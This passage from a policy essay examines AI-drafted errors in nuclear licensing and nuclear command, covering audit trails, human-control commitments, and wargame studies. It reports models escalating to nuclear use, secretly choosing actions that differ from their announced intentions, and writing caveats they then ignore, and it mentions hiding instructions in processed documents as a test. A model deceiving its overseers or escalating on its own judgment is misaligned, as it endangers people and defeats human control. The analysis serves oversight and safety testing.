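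One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The light gave no sign of its error, and the operators had few ways to detect it. They then cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Many accounts blamed the operators. A presidential commission agreed that they had made serious errors, but also found fault with their training, the control room's design, and the failure of the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC to pass on lessons from the earlier incident.

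The reply to Elish is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result, and there is some experimental support for this. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated flight task when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no difference, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often. Requiring a signature may therefore do little to make someone check more carefully if they treat it as a formality.

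Both arguments depend on whether the signer had enough time, access and authority. Time could easily be too short for a document like the 208-page Everstar draft that Nuclear News describes. If each page contained five statements to check, and each check took ten minutes, checking all 1,040 statements would take about 173 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. If a manager allowed one working day for the check, to match the day the tool took to write the draft, the engineer could check only 48 statements before signing for all of them.

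An engineer with plenty of time to check a statement may still lack access to its source. A contractor's engineer may be unable to open the plant's design files, and a weapons engineer may lack permission to read a document that the system summarised. To check the sentence about the review, an engineer needs either the review itself or the name of the person who did it.

The law helps to some extent with authority. NRC rules forbid employers to punish workers for raising safety concerns or refusing to do something they have identified as illegal. The draft Enforcement Policy puts retaliation by a senior executive at level I if it discourages others across the site from speaking up. It is less clear that an engineer who refuses to sign only because there wasn't time to check has the same protection. The pressure to sign is also usually milder than a threat of dismissal. For example, everyone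 may blame one person for a missed deadline.

Elish's description fits an engineer who has one day for the review, can't open the files and would be resented for refusing to sign. Punishing that engineer would teach the company little, and the NRC is right to be reluctant to act against employees whose managers failed them. The reply fits an engineer who had four weeks, every source and a manager who accepts refusals. A site can bring its signers closer to the second case by narrowing what they certify. A signer can tell whether they have done enough to sign "I compared every value in this section with its source, and I have seen each review it mentions", but "I reviewed this document" is too vague for that.

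### What an audit trail must hold

To assign responsibility fairly, investigators need to know what the model produced and what people did with it. Asking the model afterwards is no use, so the site has to save the evidence at the time:

| What to keep | What it could reveal about the false sentence |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Which other drafts came from the same system |
| Full prompt, including any examples | Whether the model had other plants' applications to imitate |
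| Retrieved passages, with document, page and revision | Whether any of them described a review at this plant |
| Unedited output | Whether the model or a person wrote the sentence |
| Each edit, with a name and time | Who worked on the sentence and left it in |
| Each approval, with what the person checked | Whether anyone asked to see the review |
| Time allowed, sources available and earlier refusals | Whether the signer had a real chance to catch it |

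Sites are most likely to neglect the last row, because it records the managers' conduct as well as the engineer's. Without it, anyone who traces an error through the records will always end at the signer.

The log should keep the unedited output, because running the same prompt again may not reproduce it. Users should not be able to alter the log. A log that contains a classified passage is itself classified, so a laboratory has to protect its logs as carefully as its archive. The amount of data is manageable, since a million drafting sessions of 200 kilobytes each would fit in 200 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

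### Correcting every copy

An engineer has to do the missing review to correct the error, because deleting the false sentence would still leave the plant without it. If the control rod drives are suitable for the higher power, that finding can go in the record with the new date. If they aren't, the operator has to reduce power or change the equipment.

The operator also has to tell the NRC. Under the draft Enforcement Policy, an operator that promptly finds and corrects its own error, before the NRC relies on the information or questions it, will generally face no action. Once the NRC has relied on the information, it normally takes some action even if the operator later corrects the error. This gives operators a strong reason to audit model-drafted applications soon after filing them. In the example, the inspector found the error after approval, too late for the operator to correct it before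 the NRC relied on it.

By then, other documents will have copied the sentence. Staff can follow the provenance links from each record to those that cite it, but a missed copy also hides every copy made from it. Suppose each record containing the error feeds three others, for three generations. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27, or 40 records. If staff find 90 per cent of the copies at each step, they will find

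1 + 2.7 + 2.7² + 2.7³ ≈ 31

and miss about nine, or nearly a quarter. A separate search of the text can catch some of these. For a number, it should include rounded and converted forms.

Some copies will be outside the company. The Idaho draft probably took its wrong coolant temperature from another plant's application, and a false sentence in a public filing can spread to new applications in the same way. Errors could also spread under the NRC's October 2026 rule on reusing evidence from demonstration reactors. Applicants who reuse this evidence remain responsible for meeting NRC requirements and must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Neither duty ensures that they learn of later corrections to the original analysis, so its owner should keep a list of everyone who has reused it and send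 them each correction.

At each place, staff should mark the old statement as wrong and leave it readable, as Air Force clerks do when they draw a line through a custody entry. Someone investigating a decision made before the correction needs to see the record as it stood then. In the search software, however, staff have to remove the old passage from normal results, or label it clearly, and replace any summaries made from it. Otherwise the model can retrieve the false sentence and put it into a new draft.

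The same prompt and model may have produced other false sentences, so the site should also use the audit trail to pull every draft they produced and check for claims of reviews that nobody did. Then it has to revisit the decisions that relied on the false sentences. If a crew relied on a wrong date when it replaced a part, correcting the date won't show whether the part now in the missile is still good, and somebody will have to inspect it.

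## Advice to commanders and the promise of human control

A reactor operator that finds a false sentence in its licence application can do the missing review, tell the NRC and correct the copies. But nobody can recall a land-based missile if a president launches it because of a false sentence.

There is also far less time to find the error. A missile attack can leave less than half an hour to respond, and detection, assessment and briefing use up much of that. Suppose a president has ten minutes left and a briefing with 30 factual statements. If tracing a statement to its source takes ten minutes, one person can trace only one. Thirty people could trace them all, but only if every statement came with its provenance and every checker had permission to open the source.

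Many nuclear crises would allow more than a few minutes for a decision. Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, writes for the Arms Control Association that leaders may have only minutes if they mean to launch on warning of an attack, but days or weeks in other cases. Even after a warning, a president can wait, because missile submarines at sea would survive an attack that destroyed the silos. The worst errors are therefore the ones that make waiting look more dangerous than it is, such as a false report that the enemy can now track the submarines.

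### What governments have promised

Governments have responded mainly by promising human control. Some of these promises cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover work that leads up to it.

In their 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France promise human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That can include the work of a radar operator, an intelligence analyst or a war planner, but each government can decide which actions are "critical". Shanahan points out that the paper doesn't mention AI. The US State Department included similar wording in the original draft of a declaration on military AI, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

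In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", War on the Rocks reports. The statement isn't binding, and it covers only the decision, not warning, intelligence, planning or the systems that carry an order to the forces.

US law covers carrying out an order more fully than the information behind it. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, U.S. Congress' *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It gives three examples: how the weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. Congress mostly sees opportunities for AI in early warning and planning, though it asks for particular care. The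 section doesn't mention intelligence reports, and it contains no ban, required test or penalty. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act, finished in June 2026, would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month. The draft's general rules on military AI might do more than the ban to catch false statements, because they would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near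 misses, where the report on the Chinese ship would clearly belong.

A Gillibrand bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers earlier stages of decision-making than the committee's ban does. It classifies any use of AI related to NC3 as high-consequence, along with intelligence support to lethal targeting and decision support in time-sensitive operations.

In its resolution of 1 December, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. The preamble lists hallucinations and automation bias among the dangers. The resolution covers warning and planning where they are part of those systems, but a state could argue that it does not cover an intelligence report from outside them.

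The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, so China, which is not on that list, must have abstained.

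Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quotes their own promise of human control. They may have objected because it treats human control as a stopgap until states eliminate nuclear weapons, which neither country plans to do soon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States said another resolution, on military AI in general, could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States may have had the same worry about this one. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states.

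| Commitment | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order | Warning, intelligence and planning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | If "critical" | If "critical" | Political promise |
| US and China, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Political promise |
| US section 1638 | Takes for granted that the President decides | Yes | Welcomes AI in warning and planning; silent on intelligence | Policy statement in law |
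| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Only inside command systems | Not binding |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Bans AI | Not in the nuclear ban | Not in the nuclear ban | Draft law |

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear use. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

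A government could keep any of these promises and still act on an error stated as fact. Suppose an intercepted message indicates that an enemy brigade may have moved its warheads to their launchers, but a language model's summary states that it has. An analyst passes the summary on, a commander puts it in a briefing, and the president decides. People are in control at each step, but none of them knows that the original message was uncertain.

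### Language models in simulated crises

A model can also influence a leader by recommending a course of action. Researchers have studied this by putting models in invented crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models of the GPT-4 generation run eight imaginary countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now several generations old.

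In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played a leader 14 times across 21 games, including three in which a model faced a copy of itself.

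| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of games, both sides made nuclear threats or sent other nuclear signals. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

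Payne also simulated accidents by having the software occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more violent one. The opponent could not tell that this had happened. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, though its own choices had already been extreme. In one, it had ordered a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets.

These rates are startling, but each is based on 14 appearances, and the models were playing a game that had to have a winner. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes Payne's study as one of scores of projects on a fear that film and television have long encouraged. That is a good reason not to treat a game as a forecast, but it doesn't explain why the models never made a concession.

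Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions, and many more. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country being advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among taking no forceful action, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

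The models chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of responses to the escalation scenarios. The share of responses that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. This share averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ too. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share by at most 8 percentage points.

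The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games but in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap is simply that a game offers many chances. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use in each would use nuclear weapons at least once in

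1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

or 28 per cent of games. The rest probably comes from the setting, since in a game each side reacts to the other's threats and may be losing. A low rate on single questions is therefore weak reassurance about a tool that staff would consult again and again during a crisis.

### What inconsistent advice shows

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five. An officer who asks once has a 40 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation and no way of knowing that another run would have advised against it. If two headquarters ask the same question separately, they have a 48 per cent chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) of getting conflicting advice. Each might then defend its answer as the tool's settled recommendation. This inconsistency is a serious fault in a tool that recommends actions, whichever recommendation is right.

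The inconsistency does not show that the advice is bad. The scenarios have no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions. They note that experts can disagree starkly too. If five generals would also split three to two, the model's answers might vary because the question is difficult. A multiple-choice test also leaves out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

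It also does not show how a finished product would behave. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets answers vary. A developer could turn it down, which would make the answers more uniform but not necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses. Showing the variation might be more useful, so that an officer sees "three of five runs advised waiting" instead of one confident paragraph. This would help with close judgements, but not if all five runs relied on the same false report.

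A model's written reasoning is not a dependable guide to its advice either. When people play a wargame, much of its value comes from learning how and why they made their decisions, and War on the Rocks calls the discussion afterwards essential for this. Payne had the models write down their reasoning before they acted, so they did not have to reconstruct it later. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and in the same turn it escalated to a strategic nuclear threat. An officer who read that caveat in a briefing could easily assume that the recommendation accounted for it.

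All three studies measured which actions models choose. Commanders are more likely to use models to summarise intelligence, but none of the studies measured how often such summaries contain factual errors. A model that never recommended a nuclear strike could still misidentify a brigade in a summary.

### The case for faster advice

People who want AI in nuclear command are worried about the same shortage of time. Staff already must collect reports, compare them and prepare options in a hurry, and a tired officer can overlook the one report that contradicts the rest. Suppose a headquarters has 12 minutes and spends eight collecting and comparing reports and four questioning the result. If software cuts the first task to two minutes, ten are left for questions. On this view, General Cotton's wish to prepare options in minutes and Congress's interest in early warning both make sense. In *What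 happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the research institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand the risks better.

Some analysts want language models to help people think about a crisis before it happens. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes using them to understand how a conflict might escalate, while leaving the launch decision to people. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, predicts that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining.

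There is a strong argument for using models in peacetime, when planners have months to examine an idea and can run a model a hundred times. Inconsistency is even useful then, because five different answers suggest five paths a crisis might take. It becomes a problem if someone presents one answer as a prediction of what Russia will do.

In a crisis, the argument depends on how the saved minutes are used. Staff could use them to question the assessment, or superiors could expect the briefing sooner. Heritage's list of key points from Peters's article includes a sentence that closely matches one of Shanahan's, saying that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Where Shanahan's sentence also warns against "significantly accelerating nuclear decision timelines", the Heritage version has an ellipsis. The ellipsis may only be there to save space,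 but supporters and critics disagree most about speed.

### Errors from outside the nuclear system

Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks. They now see modest progress towards agreement on human control, and call China's 2024 commitment a valuable first step, with much work still to do. Nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon, so governments have some time to write rules before anyone builds the systems.

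But Shanahan's main warning is about tools like those the Pentagon has already used for planning and intelligence analysis in Iran. A system unrelated to nuclear weapons can produce an assessment that ends up in a nuclear briefing, and leaders may not know that AI shaped what they are reading. Shanahan considers this risk more immediate than most people realise and fears that it will give leaders false confidence in their information.

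A simple calculation shows how an error outside NC3 could change the meaning of a warning inside it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an attack after a warning = odds before it × strength of the warning

A warning's strength is how many times more likely it is during an attack than when there is no attack. Suppose it is 1,000. On an ordinary day, an officer might put the odds of an attack at one in a million. The warning raises them to one in 1,000, so the officer suspects a fault. But if an AI-written summary has wrongly reported that the enemy's leaders have moved into bunkers, the officer might start from odds of one in 1,000. The same warning would then lead the officer to think an attack is as likely as not, even though the sensors worked as before and the warning system contained no AI.

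Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This is easy to do and would have helped with the ship report, but the disclosure could soon become uninformative. If analysts use AI to fix the grammar of every report, every report will carry the same label. A useful label would say what the model did, such as translating an intercept or concluding that a cargo was nuclear.

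Shanahan also wrote, in September 2025, that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems. That was probably too reassuring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was integral to its mission. The accounts may differ partly because people disagree about what counts as AI and what counts as NC3. If a government doesn't count the intelligence software as a nuclear system, a commitment that covers only nuclear systems won't apply to that software.

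### Testing tools before use

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a standard risk assessment for both NC3 and warhead upkeep, with stricter oversight where a failure could affect escalation. Software that models how a warhead ages, for example, would get a lighter review than software that interprets a missile warning.

Assessors would measure how often a model makes things up, using data similar to what it would process in service. Some of that data would have to be secret. They would also test the model together with its operators, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Finally, they would attack the system, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the model processes.

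The second test is the most valuable part because it would measure whether the person in the loop notices errors. Earlier experiments on automation bias found that people can't be relied on to do so. Tests of how often a model makes things up would have the usual limits, because testers can't draw sample questions from a war that hasn't happened.

Several defence offices and the NNSA would write the framework, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. Strategic Command knows the work best, but it is also the customer and has waited years for a faster tool, so it is not an ideal judge of whether to reject one. The proposal would also give the Digital Office and DARPA seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Pentagon's and the Energy Department's nuclear work, so that people who know how AI fails would take part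 in decisions about what to buy.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, puts more weight on independence. A fail-safe review broadly examines a country's nuclear weapons and related systems to find ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), traces the idea to a US advisory committee that reported in 1992. Sam Nunn, the former senator who had prompted that review, proposed in 2020 that every nuclear-armed state conduct one. NTI reports that Congress ordered a new US review in the defence act for 2022 and that the reviewers finished in 2024.

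In September 2026 NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that take account of AI. It argues that human control is not enough if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that people need it to keep up. It adds that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave as designed and that testers can validate them adequately.

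A review has two advantages over the Federation's framework. It can follow an error across the whole enterprise, from an intelligence database to a briefing, while the framework would assess one tool at a time. A government can also conduct a review without negotiating with anybody, as NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out, and that matters a great deal after the UN vote.

The drawback is that reviews are rare. The two American ones were thirty-two years apart. Even if the next came after five years, a command that changed its model every six months would go through ten models in that time. A review could still find lasting weaknesses, such as two warning sources that depend on the same software, but someone else would have to test each new model. The two proposals therefore work better together.

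Other countries also learn very little from a domestic review. China and the United States can't read each other's reviews. The summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. Two governments could agree, for instance, to treat a warning of an attack as confirmed only if two sources that share no AI model support it. Each would have trouble verifying the other's compliance, but its own officers would still have a definite rule to follow.

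### Evidence that could settle the argument about speed

Everyone named here wants a person to decide whether to launch. Supporters expect AI to give that person more time and better information, while Shanahan and NTI expect it to create pressure to act faster on unchecked information. Neither side has much direct evidence. The false alarm of 1979 shows that trained officers can reject a convincing but false warning in six minutes when they can check it against independent sensors. The ship report shows that a chatbot's error can get far into a process before anyone checks it. But these are single cases, and neither compares people who have AI with people who don't.

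Strategic Command could make that comparison in its own exercises. Half the teams would have the tool, and every team would have the same few minutes. In some exercises, the organisers would plant a false statement in the intelligence. In others, they would hide a true report showing that the apparent attack is a false alarm. Teams with the tool should find the hidden report more often if supporters are right, and pass on the false statement more often if critics are right.

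The comparison would not need to be very large. If teams without the tool passed on the false statement 10 per cent of the time and teams with it did so 30 per cent of the time, about 62 exercises in each group would give the organisers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would have to keep the deadline realistic, because a team with an hour to spare could look up the source.
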